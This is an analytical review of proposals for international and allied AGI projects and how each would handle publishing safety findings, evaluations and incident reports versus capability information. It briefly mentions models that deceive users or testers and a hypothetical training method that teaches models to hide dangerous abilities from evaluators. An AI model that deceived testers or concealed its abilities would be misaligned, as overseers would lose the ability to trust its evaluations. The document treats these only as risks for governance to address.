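# What proposals for international and allied AGI projects say about publishing safety research

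## What a joint AGI project would have to publish or keep secret

A joint AGI project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without a settled meaning, under the sponsorship and oversight of several governments. The research group Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses the term for a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, which is a higher bar than some others set. So far these projects exist only as proposals. Their models include CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954; Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network; and the wartime secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Some would admit every state and some only allies.

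Many of the designs include strong security, because anyone who stole the finished model could run it. Inside the project, staff would learn which training methods produce a model that does what its users ask, which dangerous abilities appear in testing, and what nearly went wrong. Regulators, other developers and the governments of countries outside the project would need this safety information, but some of it would also help others build the same systems.

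In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that a safety-minded laboratory should vet its research thoroughly before sharing it, even with researchers from the states that signed up, because safety research could help others build more powerful AI. They give a hypothetical example. Today's large models are "black boxes", whose inner workings their makers cannot follow. The laboratory might look for ways to get the same ability from a smaller black box, with more of the system in a form that people can understand. But anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and get something much more powerful. They do not estimate how much safety research would carry this risk.

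### Safety findings and capability information

Here, "safety findings" means alignment research, evaluation results and incident reports. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might, for example, produce a method for telling from a model's internal activity that it is deceiving its user. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that interpretability researchers need access to a model's inner workings, though perhaps not those of the newest model, while people who design tests can often just send the model questions and read its answers. So interpretability results tend to come from work that requires more access to the project's secrets.

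An evaluation result is what a test of a model showed about its dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation among the abilities that evaluators may look for. It also describes a randomised controlled trial, suggested by a researcher named Righetti, to find out whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Every government would want to know the result of that trial. Lesser tests are harder to interpret. A model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Outsiders would therefore learn rather little from a score alone. To interpret it, they would need to know the exact tasks, the prompts and how far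 the model got, which are the details a project would be most nervous about releasing.

An incident report is an account of a harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system or the security of the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends response plans for the theft of a model, an internal power grab and the discovery of unacceptable risks, and incident reports might cover the same kinds of events. A report on a theft would warn other governments that a dangerous model had been stolen, but it might also show future thieves how to get in.

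The other category is capability information, which consists of the model weights, algorithms, training methods and data that would help someone else build an equally powerful system. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Weights are clearly not safety findings, but training methods are much harder to classify because alignment techniques are often training methods themselves.

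### Who might see a finding

A project can share a finding with its staff, with its member governments, or with the public, which here includes non-member states. A publication rule specifies what a project releases, to which of these audiences, and on what conditions.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate reason for openness at each of three levels. Managers who can see what is happening can fix problems early. Member countries can check that the institution is on track. The public can check that the member countries are keeping to the goals they set themselves. If the paper is right about the public's role, sharing information only with governments is not enough, because the public needs it to check on them.

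The boundaries between the audiences are blurry. Scientists at MAGIC would work in separate compartments, so a colleague in the same building might count as an outsider. Hausenloy and colleagues also want broad participation in a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI but narrow participation in the most sensitive research, so a government could accept all the restrictions and still learn little of what the laboratory found. Forethought's plan would let companies buy non-voting shares in the project, so a circular to "members" might reach firms that would profit from a good training method.

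### Why states might build AI together

The simplest reason for a joint project is money. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues (2024) estimate that a competitive European effort would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and judge that no single European government or company could fund this. Leicht argues similarly in *The Moonshot* that middle powers in general have capital markets too shallow to finance frontier AI privately, and that no one government could pay for it alone. Even the United States might welcome help, since Forethought expects the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold.

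A project without serious rivals could stop to fix safety problems, which is hard for developers in a race. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would halt if it could not.

States might also join to keep a check on one another. Forethought wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Smaller countries have a similar motive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists sovereignty and more influence over global AI governance as benefits of a partnership.

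Forethought expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and worries that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. Hausenloy and colleagues give a reason to publish safety research when they concede that centralising and suppressing it could slow it down, because many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress.

What members would want released also depends on why they joined. Governments that joined to share costs may not want to give away what they paid for, but those that joined to monitor one another need to see the evaluation results. If the project had a monopoly, pausing would be easier, but outsiders would have no comparable model on which to repeat its tests and would have to rely on whatever the project chose to tell them.

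### The main proposals

The following proposals would build or acquire frontier AI, meaning AI at the leading edge of ability:

- Hausenloy and colleagues (October 2023) want MAGIC, one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, propose the same institution.
- Ho and colleagues (July 2023) outline a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop or acquire cutting-edge AI and distribute it. They present it as an option to explore and doubt parts of it themselves.
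- Tolga Bilge, in a draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review, wants a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above a set amount of training computation.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and others (2024), also in that review, want an international joint AI lab for models above a "tolerable" level of risk.
- Juijn and colleagues (2024) and Petropoulos and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.
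- A column in the Taipei Times (2025) sets out an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory that would give its base models away.
- *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025), from the University of Oxford, describes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would pool data, computing and research to reach the frontier.
- Leicht wants a coalition of liberal democracies among the middle powers to build frontier AI, probably against American pressure.
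- Forethought (January 2026) wants "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States and eight allies would found a project and contract the development out to companies. The idea, as *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, is to give the other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to Washington.

Several of these plans would also forbid outsiders to do the same work above a certain amount of training computation, but their limits differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Bilge would set the limit at 10^23 arithmetic operations and Miotti and Wasil at 10^24, both below the roughly 10^25 used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Forethought suggests 10^27. The lower the limit, the more of the world's AI research would happen inside the project and be subject to its publication rule.

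"CERN for AI" can also mean a body that studies safety and need not build frontier models. A 2024 essay on this version from Chatham House, the London think tank, lists the computer scientist Gary Marcus among those who see the CERN model as a way to advance safety research. Ho and colleagues describe a similar body, the AI Safety Project. Such a body would depend on AI companies for access to their best models, so many of the secrets involved would belong to the companies. Chatham House expects that even when a company publishes a safety discovery, it will do so after a delay.

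Other agreements would only restrict development. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could order a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is another example. These treaties raise questions about who sees an audit, but they would not create a laboratory with its own discoveries to publish. Governments' public demands are closer to these treaties than to a shared laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

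### Explicit rules, implied rules and silence

Some proposals contain an explicit rule on safety findings, even if it is only a sentence. Ho and colleagues put theirs in a footnote. Other proposals never mention safety findings, but readers can infer a rule from their general provisions on secrecy, ownership or voting. For instance, Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of all the intellectual property it produces, so presumably the project would also decide what to release. The drafters might reject that inference.

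A proposal counts as silent if its full text contains no rule on releasing safety findings, even if its general provisions point to an answer. Searching a summary is not enough to establish this, as the footnote in Ho and colleagues shows. Silence is more surprising in Forethought's draft treaty, which is detailed enough to give the United States 52% of the votes, than in a newspaper column. Forethought does, however, call its plan a work in progress and expects to be wrong about the specifics.

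### Where the proposals part

The most basic disagreement is over whether anyone can separate safety findings from capability information. Ho and colleagues assume this is possible, with members sharing safety insights with the world and keeping commercially valuable innovations to themselves. The smaller-black-box method would be both a safety insight and a commercially valuable innovation.

The proposals also differ on who should see a finding. Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be the exception. They would assign research programmes to security tiers, which determine who may see the work, and confine sensitive work to an upper tier. Hausenloy and colleagues would instead keep research inside the project by default until it passes a review.

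Finally, a joint project needs a person, board or vote with the authority to decide whether to publish a disputed finding, and not every proposal names one. Hausenloy and colleagues ask for thorough vetting without saying who would do it. If the founders don't name anyone, the decision will probably fall to whoever runs the project from day to day, and those people have the most to lose from publishing an embarrassing test result or a report of a break-in.

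## Proposals that publish by default, on CERN's example

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that the laboratory shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and that its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The member states kept this wording when they amended the Convention in 1971.

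Article II has no exception for sensitive results. Article III lets a member state withhold information it holds if sharing it would harm that state's security, but this does not cover CERN's own discoveries. Article II also gives no one the job of deciding whether a result is too dangerous to release. The question would presumably go to CERN's Council, where each state has one vote and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. But the Council could not remove the publication rule by a vote alone, because every member state has to accept an amendment in writing.

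### Why CERN could promise to publish

CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish depend on each other. Weapons research needs secrecy, so a laboratory that did any would soon have results it could not publish. If CERN withheld some results, governments would have reason to wonder whether it was following the ban.

*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by the physicist John Ellis of how strictly CERN applies these rules. Ellis once went with a Director-General of CERN to meet a possible partner, and the talks collapsed when the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. CERN dropped another institute after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some of CERN's partners do both civilian and military research, but fences divide their campuses, and CERN works only with the people on the civilian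 side. Ellis sees the duty to publish as a further obstacle to working with military institutes. He thinks that avoiding military research is a large part of why CERN could host teams from India and Pakistan, or from Iran and the United States. However, in 2024 CERN let its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse, though it still publishes its results to the whole world.

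CERN's founders wanted openness for its own sake. François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped set up CERN, recalled in *Origins* (2014) that the military use of physics had brought secrecy and cut off communication between research centres. He said that CERN's statutes were deliberately written to do the opposite.

CERN's founders also chose a subject that made openness easy. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), an article in Physics Today by the historian John Krige, describes how the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a shared European laboratory in 1950. Many Europeans hoped it would have a nuclear reactor as well as a particle accelerator. Rabi firmly opposed the reactor because reactors were too close to atomic power, and he expected each government to put its national interests, and its private nuclear dealings with Washington, ahead of the shared laboratory. So CERN got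 accelerators, and its scientists could talk freely because they had little that any government wanted to classify. Krige adds a less idealistic motive, which was that an open laboratory was a good place for American scientists to find out what their European and Soviet colleagues could do.

### What the campaigns for a "CERN for AI" say

Many people who want a "CERN for AI" are thinking of CERN's size and independence more than its publication rule. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), a confederation of European AI laboratories and one of the idea's main advocates. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they list six attributes that they think explain CERN's success. The list includes its founding treaty, public funding and single site, but not publishing results.

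CLAIRE's most detailed plan, *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written with euRobotics, proposes roughly €100 billion of public money over six years to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI. It has no rule on publishing results of any kind. The laboratory would have testing facilities, but the plan doesn't cover who would see the test results. The laboratory would also hold sensitive data, so presumably some material would stay inside it.

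Other statements from the same people lean towards openness. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) calls for a public effort to make state-of-the-art AI research and technology "available broadly and publicly". Hoos and Irgens wrote in October 2023 that the benefits of the research should reach industry and society broadly. This suggests that a laboratory on these lines would publish most of its alignment research. But neither statement separates alignment research from capability information, and if "technology" includes the models, the laboratory would publish both. The main concern in both statements is Europe's dependence on a few American companies, and a European firm that wants to escape this dependence needs the model more than it needs a paper on the model's safety.

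CLAIRE and euRobotics also propose that researchers come to the hub for a fixed time and then go home to share what they have learned. CERN does the same, and Hoos and Irgens cite this as one reason for its success. At a frontier AI laboratory, such rotation would undercut any rule about what may be published, because departing researchers would know the training methods too.

Gary Marcus has put more weight on safety. Chatham House says the safety body that he and others support would have a mission grounded in scientific openness. This suggests the body would publish its safety findings, but Chatham House gives no rule for exceptions. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, petitioned in 2023 for a CERN-like facility for open-source AI. That goes beyond CERN's rule, since open-source AI normally means releasing model weights.

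The European Commission also invokes CERN. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, in a passage quoted by Juijn and colleagues, and said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens think this is mostly rhetoric. They say the Commission has produced a plan for several large supercomputers and a set of research grants, with nothing like CERN's treaty or its independence. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that RAISE, the Commission's initiative for AI in science, should become an independent institution with a central hub and a network of research programmes across the continent. Much of this debate is about who would run the institution and how concentrated it would be. If Hoos and Irgens are right that the Commission is mainly handing out grants, the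 universities and institutes that win them would probably decide what to publish, within the terms of the grant.

### Frazier's risk research body

Frazier (2024) argues more directly for disclosure in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, proposes an international body that would only study the risks of AI, so nearly all of its findings would be about safety. He expects it to disclose its methods and findings more freely than a company or a national laboratory could, because it would have no trade secrets or state secrets to protect.

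Frazier's example of how this might work is car safety in the United States. A federal agency and an institute funded by insurers both crash-test new cars and publish their test protocols, along with results that ordinary buyers can follow. Regulators use the results to tighten their standards, and the next cars face harder tests. AI evaluation results could be used in the same way. The analogy is weaker on secrecy, because a report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen might help someone who wants to make one, while a report that a car's door buckles at 40 miles an hour is of little use to anyone who wants to cause a crash.

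Some risk research would be easy to publish. For example, Frazier quotes Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel, who want tools to measure how much misinformation is circulating and how much of it comes from AI. Frazier proposes no rule for what to withhold in harder cases, but accepts that total transparency towards the public would go too far. Frazier objects less to OpenAI's omission of certain information when it released GPT-4 than to the company's complete discretion over what to omit. By that standard, someone other than the research body's own managers should have the final say on what it withholds, but Frazier doesn't suggest who.

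Frazier doubts that a CERN for AI would work. Governments now see AI as a matter of national security, and Frazier expects them to hold back the money, data and experts that CERN's founders were willing to pool. Frazier thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews and reports on existing research, is more realistic. Because such a panel would mostly work from published research, it would have few secrets, but it might never learn of an alarming test result that a company had kept to itself.

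### The two institutions in Ho and colleagues

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI" from a "CERN for AI Safety". Ho and colleagues had made a similar distinction a year earlier between a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project. Of their two proposals, only the AI Safety Project has a publication rule.

The Safety Project would have its own computing power and engineers but would rely on AI companies for advanced models. In their footnote, Ho and colleagues write that its safety insights "should be publicized for international use". Member states could jointly own its other commercially valuable innovations, or license them cheaply. These benefits are meant to give countries a reason to join, since anyone could read the safety research for free. But members would get less for their money if more of the project's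 work counted as safety research, so they would have an incentive to label borderline findings as commercial. Ho and colleagues don't say who would apply the labels.

Their broad definition of safety research includes ways of evaluating a model's reliability and dangerous abilities, training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and procedures for security, monitoring and responding to accidents. The footnote therefore seems to cover alignment research and at least the methods behind evaluation results. It is less clear whether it covers incident reports, because research on how to respond to accidents is different from an account of a particular accident at the project.

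Ho and colleagues worry that someone working in the Safety Project might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how its makers had built it. They suggest limiting membership, dividing up information so that few people see all of it, controlling how researchers use the models, and reviewing work internally. They think this could reduce the danger of leaks while still leaving the results open to proper scientific scrutiny. Their worries are all about access to the models, and they never discuss whether a published safety finding could itself help somebody build a more powerful system, as with the smaller-black-box method that Hausenloy and colleagues imagine. An internal review might catch such a finding, but it would need a standard for refusing publication, and the footnote doesn't include one.

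*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) comes closer to addressing this problem. It warns that joint safety research on CERN's model could spread dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and calls for careful membership restrictions and information security. It also describes insights being shared "between leading nations", a much smaller audience than the one in Ho and colleagues' footnote.

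Ho and colleagues expect that the Frontier AI Collaborative would probably also do safety research, and that with more money it could become a world-leading Safety Project. The rule in the footnote might then carry over, but this is an inference, and the Collaborative could have its own models to protect, whereas the Safety Project would mostly be protecting other people's secrets. The Collaborative might use its models to repair security holes in critical infrastructure, for example, and Ho and colleagues warn that systems good enough for such work would be exceptionally easy to misuse. They want tight restrictions on moving the weights, and they are unsure whether the Collaborative could spread the benefits of AI without also spreading dangerous technology.

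### The case for publishing

The best reason to publish alignment research is that other developers could then use it. A technique that stays inside the project makes only the project's own models safer, and an accident with someone else's model could still hurt every member state. Companies have little reason to pay for work that mainly benefits others. Chatham House's examples of such work are benchmarks that test a model's robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful bias. Once one of these exists, letting another country use it costs almost nothing.

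Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Suppose the project announces that a new training method stops its models from deceiving their users. Other researchers can check this only if they have the method and can try it on their own models. For this reason, Frazier wants the research body to disclose its methods as well as its findings. This is a lot to ask, because researchers need more than a summary to repeat an experiment, and the full details are what a security officer would most want to withhold.

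Another argument for publishing is that it builds trust. The IPCC lets governments criticise its drafts, including governments that would prefer a less alarming report, and Frazier thinks this is how it earned its reputation for scientific integrity. The drafts of its Fifth Assessment Report drew more than 142,000 comments. If a joint AGI project told an outside government that a model was safe but gave it nothing to examine, the government couldn't check the claim. The project wouldn't have to publish everything to earn trust, though, because a government might be satisfied if its own experts could inspect the work in private.

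Supporters also expect openness to help with recruitment. Hoos, quoted by Chatham House, describes a CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would attract talent from all over the world. Frazier thinks that foreign experts, and some of the country's own citizens, would hesitate to join a body that served one country's aims. Alexander Glazov makes a similar point about DESY, the German research centre where he works, which began debating in 2024 whether to allow military research. He writes in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that many physicists chose such places because the work was strictly non-military, and he expects that allowing military research would force some to choose between their beliefs and their jobs.

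The argument that openness attracts talent seems the weakest of these for AI. Frazier also reports that AI companies have lured experts away from universities, where they were freer to publish, apparently because many of them care more about pay and computing power. Openness might help a joint project attract academics and people with a strong sense of public duty, but it would probably not be enough to win over the engineers who know how to train the largest models.

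### CERN had little to hide

The obvious objection is that publishing by default is safe for CERN but would not be for a frontier AI laboratory. Frazier, who likes much about CERN, concedes that any path from particle collisions to a weapon is very indirect, if one exists, while national security experts already want AI in their countries' defence plans.

CERN was also protected by how hard its machinery is to build. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. A rival who had read every CERN paper would still have to build a collider. A frontier laboratory's training methods have some of the same protection, since a thief would need a huge number of chips to use them. Its weights have much less protection, because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training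 one.

CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to copy. A joint project could promise to do no military work, but a general-purpose model that can find security holes for a hospital can also find them for an army. CERN's practice of working only with the civilian side of an institute would not help much either, because staff on the military side could read the same papers.

EU export law might restrict what a European laboratory could publish. Agustín Sabio-Vera, another contributor to Altmann and colleagues' collection, explains that a 2021 EU regulation requires research institutions to control exports of sensitive technology, and that an "export" can be an email or an international publication. Basic research is exempt, but Sabio-Vera finds the definitions vague enough to leave universities unsure what the rules require of them. Work on frontier models would probably raise export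 control questions more often than particle physics does.

Supporters of openness can reply that an AI laboratory could choose its subject, as CERN did. A body that studied safety and never trained a frontier model would have far fewer secrets. Interpretability researchers may not need the latest models, so they could work on older ones that are less valuable to a thief. Evaluations are a harder case for openness. Ho and colleagues think test designers can work without a copy of the model, but Chatham House reports a concern that they may need one, which would bring back the security problem.

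The reply is a good one for a CERN for AI Safety, at least if older models are similar enough to new ones. Researchers who work on older models will miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. To study the newest models, researchers will need the companies' permission and may have to accept their terms on publication. The body could still promise to publish whatever it learns from models that are already public.

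Rabi kept the reactor out of CERN so that governments would have nothing to fight over. A joint AGI project can't make the same choice about a frontier model, because it would exist to build one. It could publish safety findings by default only if it could separate them from capability information. Whether it could do so depends on the research itself and can't be settled from CERN's history. The Centre for Future Generations names its own design after CERN but doesn't adopt CERN's rule of publishing by default.

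## Proposals that split research into open and secure tiers

In 2024, Juijn and colleagues proposed a European CERN for AI that would publish part of its research as freely as CERN does and guard the rest. They expect its work to be valuable enough to attract spies and thieves, but they think most of it would be safe to share. They therefore proposed a lower security tier for research that outsiders could see and join, and an upper tier for work that could do serious harm if misused. In January 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues, mostly the same team at the same think tank, kept the two tiers and worked out who would run the institution.

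### What each tier protects against

The tiers use a scale from RAND, an American think tank that graded the security AI companies need. As Juijn and colleagues summarise it, each security level should stop attackers with a certain amount of money:

| Security level | Attacks it should usually stop | Attacker's rough resources | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | Lower |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Lower |
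| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking institutions | $10 million | Upper |
| 5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations | $1 billion | Neither, at first |

The upper tier would hold any model that crosses a risk threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which extra protection starts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already set such thresholds for themselves. The tier would also hold some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering, and a unit called RAID that would deal with reports of dangerous AI.

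The laboratory would store the weights of upper-tier models centrally, limit which employees could access them, and inspect its data centres for intruders. It would protect algorithmic improvements at level 3 as well, and might set up decoy systems to catch hackers. Staff would face level 4 checks, including occasional tests of their integrity. If the models became valuable enough, the upper tier might have to move to level 5, or the laboratory might add a third tier.

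Everything else would go in the lower tier. Juijn and colleagues give interpretability as an example of safety work there, so presumably much of the alignment research would be open. But they don't require anyone to publish it. They promise datasets to academics across Europe. They also offer companies access as partners, which is different from publishing the research.

Level 2 security wouldn't stop an attacker with $1 million to spend, so a foreign intelligence service could probably steal unpublished work in the lower tier, while a university outside the partnership couldn't read it. This is close to the worst arrangement for safety findings, and it gives the laboratory a good reason to publish nearly everything it leaves in the lower tier.

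Interpretability also fits the lower tier less neatly than the plan suggests. Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to take it up partly because further progress seems to need a lot of computing power, which suggests work on large models. Once a model passes a risk threshold, its weights belong in the upper tier. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals, so they would have to work in the upper tier or study a weaker model. Research on how the most dangerous models work would therefore start out under the strictest controls, even though it is the research outsiders have the most reason to want.

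### Why not secure everything?

Putting the whole laboratory under the upper tier's rules would make it harder to recruit staff and work with outsiders, though it would be simpler and avoid disputes over which work belongs in which tier. Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 staff, many of whom they hope to attract from industry, and the laboratory would have to persuade all of them to accept the integrity tests and restricted access. It would also lose most of its outside collaborators, while Petropoulos and colleagues want many of the research programmes to run through partner institutions across Europe so that more member countries benefit. With two tiers, countries that the founders don't fully trust could still become partial members, with access only to the less sensitive work.

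Reddel and Pataki argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the laboratory could quickly overtake the leading companies in open-tier research, because those companies invest far more in capability than in safety.

Another argument for sorting whole programmes rather than single papers is that managers who ruled on each paper could hold back the embarrassing ones and cite security. When a programme is open from the start, a manager who wants to suppress one result has to explain how it differs from the others.

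### RAID

Juijn and colleagues propose a body called RAID, short for Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure. If a company discovered that criminals had used its model to break into a bank, for example, it could report this to RAID, whose own experts would assess how serious it was. RAID would then pass the report to an authority that could act on it, probably the EU's cybersecurity agency. RAID would keep responsibility for risks specific to AI, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

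RAID would also test frontier models and coordinate the disclosure of any dual-use capabilities it found. Juijn and colleagues don't define coordinated disclosure, but in computer security it usually means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. RAID would report mainly to national authorities. The public might hear about a dangerous capability later, but the plan has no deadline by which RAID must publish.

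Juijn and colleagues want RAID to be independent of regulators, so that companies have less reason to keep quiet about their accidents. This is sensible, but RAID would be part of a laboratory meant to compete with those companies. A firm that trusts RAID not to fine it might still be reluctant to tell a competitor how its model failed. Juijn and colleagues describe RAID as an independent body that governments and industry can trust, but they don't explain how it would be independent of the laboratory's managers.

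The plan also leaves unclear what RAID would do about the laboratory's own accidents. RAID's experts could presumably test the laboratory's models, but the incident reports in the plan come from outside the laboratory. If someone broke into the laboratory and copied a model, the plan would not require the managers to tell RAID, or RAID to tell anyone else.

### Secrecy as the exception

Petropoulos and colleagues give much more thought to what the public should learn. They base much of their design on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Such agencies give their programme directors money and unusual freedom. Petropoulos and colleagues think the laboratory must balance this freedom with transparency. Secrecy would be the exception, and hiding information without a clear security reason should be "a red flag that could end programs".

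To keep outsiders informed, they adopt several measures from Dean W. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, two writers on AI policy. The laboratory would publish safety assessments and protect whistleblowers. It would also disclose what its models can do and what goals it has given them, even while the models are still in training. Early disclosure would give other governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but it would also show rivals what was possible.

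These measures suit evaluation results better than alignment research. A safety assessment could report that a model had deceived its testers and that the problem had been fixed, without describing the fix. Petropoulos and colleagues also don't specify how much detail an assessment must contain, and outsiders would learn little from bare scores.

The proposals also don't say who would write the assessments. If the laboratory's own staff wrote them, they would be judging their own work. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, calls it a clear conflict of interest when developers evaluate their own models, and adds that outside evaluators may go easy on a developer to keep their access. A public laboratory has less commercial pressure than a company, but its managers would still want their models to pass.

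The blueprint also calls for a group of independent experts, the Mission Alignment Board, to audit the institution and publish parts of its findings. Managers would have no influence over the published parts. The audits would focus on strategic questions, because Petropoulos and colleagues think public institutions often account for every small expense while nobody can explain why a large programme began. The public would probably learn little from these audits about what a particular model did in a test, but the board could reasonably treat secrecy as a strategic question and report how many programmes were in the upper tier and whether they belonged there.

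### Releasing models and releasing findings

The most detailed release policy in the blueprint is about models. It has three stages, which Petropoulos and colleagues adapted from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*:

- **Open.** The laboratory would at first release its models for anyone to use, so that start-ups could build on them.
- **Licensed.** When a model was too dangerous to release openly, qualified firms could get its weights in return for funding the laboratory's programmes.
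- **Hosted.** For models that raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the model for customers on its own computers.

None of this determines whether the laboratory publishes its safety findings. It could host a model and still publish every test of it, or release a model openly and not disclose a security breach that occurred during its development.

The stages affect how much outsiders would depend on what the laboratory published. Any competent researcher with enough computing power can repeat tests on an open model. Only licensees could look inside a licensed model, and the plan offers licences to firms with products to sell, not to safety researchers. Outsiders could at best send questions to a hosted model and read the answers. The laboratory's duty to publish its findings ought therefore to become stronger as its models become more closed, but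 Petropoulos and colleagues don't connect the two.

### Who decides

A programme would begin with a three-month incubation period, during which its director would refine the plan with help from a panel of independent experts. The panel would then recommend whether to approve it, after which the laboratory's leadership would place the programme in the upper or lower tier. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams, with very little outside collaboration.

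Petropoulos and colleagues propose that an Executive Director lead the institution with four other directors, responsible for research, infrastructure, security and operations. The five would be collectively responsible for internal decisions, but the Executive Director would have "overriding power" and could dismiss the other four. If the Director of Research wanted a programme open and the Director of Security wanted it closed, the Executive Director would decide.

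Independent experts would sit on a Scaling and Deployment Board outside the Executive Director's authority. They would advise on expanding programmes and on how widely to share models. They would also help the leadership write a Safety and Security Framework, with stricter rules as models passed certain thresholds, and they would audit whether the laboratory followed it. The board could criticise a decision to withhold a finding, but the blueprint gives it no power to order publication.

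The Member Representative Board would be the highest body, with one political representative from each member country and possibly one from the European Commission to break ties. It would appoint the Executive Director, approve the Safety and Security Framework, and approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" that the expert board proposed. The weight of each country's vote might depend partly on how much it had paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

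"Dissemination" probably doesn't include publishing a sensitive paper, because Petropoulos and colleagues say the expert board advises on programmes and models, and they want governments to stay out of day-to-day decisions. But if the word does cover research, the expert board could bypass the Executive Director by proposing to release a finding and asking the governments to approve.

The blueprint does not explicitly give anyone the job of settling disputes over findings, but it probably leaves the decision to the Executive Director. The governments could replace an Executive Director who abused this power, and a whistleblower or an audit might expose the abuse. But these checks would mostly work after the laboratory had withheld the finding, and the governments would know only what they learned from quarterly reports, their expert advisers or a leak.

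### When a finding doesn't fit its programme's tier

The leadership would choose a programme's tier before most of its results existed, and the programme would then run for five to seven years. Some findings would turn out more or less dangerous than expected.

An open programme might produce a dangerous paper. Juijn and colleagues admire research that changes patterns inside a model to make its answers more honest. The same technique might also make a model less honest, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Lower-tier programmes would typically involve partner institutions, so drafts could be on computers in several countries before anyone noticed the problem. Neither report has a procedure for holding back a single paper. The leadership could presumably move the whole programme to the upper tier, but would then have to cut off most of the partners.

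A secure programme might discover something that outsiders urgently need to know, such as that a training method used by other companies teaches models to hide dangerous abilities from testers. Under the 2024 plan, RAID could warn national authorities. Under the 2025 plan, a public safety assessment might reveal that the laboratory's own model had hidden its abilities. It would be more useful to other developers to learn that the training method was the cause, but the laboratory may regard that as capability information. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the focus to shift to sharing breakthroughs at the end of a programme's life, which could be years too late to warn other developers.

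The best defence of the design is that a tier determines how the laboratory protects its work and who may take part, not what it may publish. Secrecy is supposed to be exceptional even in the upper tier, and public safety assessments would be of little use without the most dangerous models. A secure programme could therefore protect its model weights and still publish safety warnings promptly. Juijn and colleagues also imagine a hybrid in which some research stays open and only the dual-use part moves to the upper tier.

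The blueprint also has some ways to catch mistakes. The expert panel that helped to plan a programme could keep evaluating it and point out if its work had become more sensitive. Petropoulos and colleagues also want a Responsible Governance Plan, which would list events that trigger new checks and the measures to take in response. Their examples cover very risky model releases and a general tightening of security, but the Mission Alignment Board, which would draft the plan, could easily add a rule sending any dual-use result from an open programme to the Scaling and Deployment Board for a quick review before publication.

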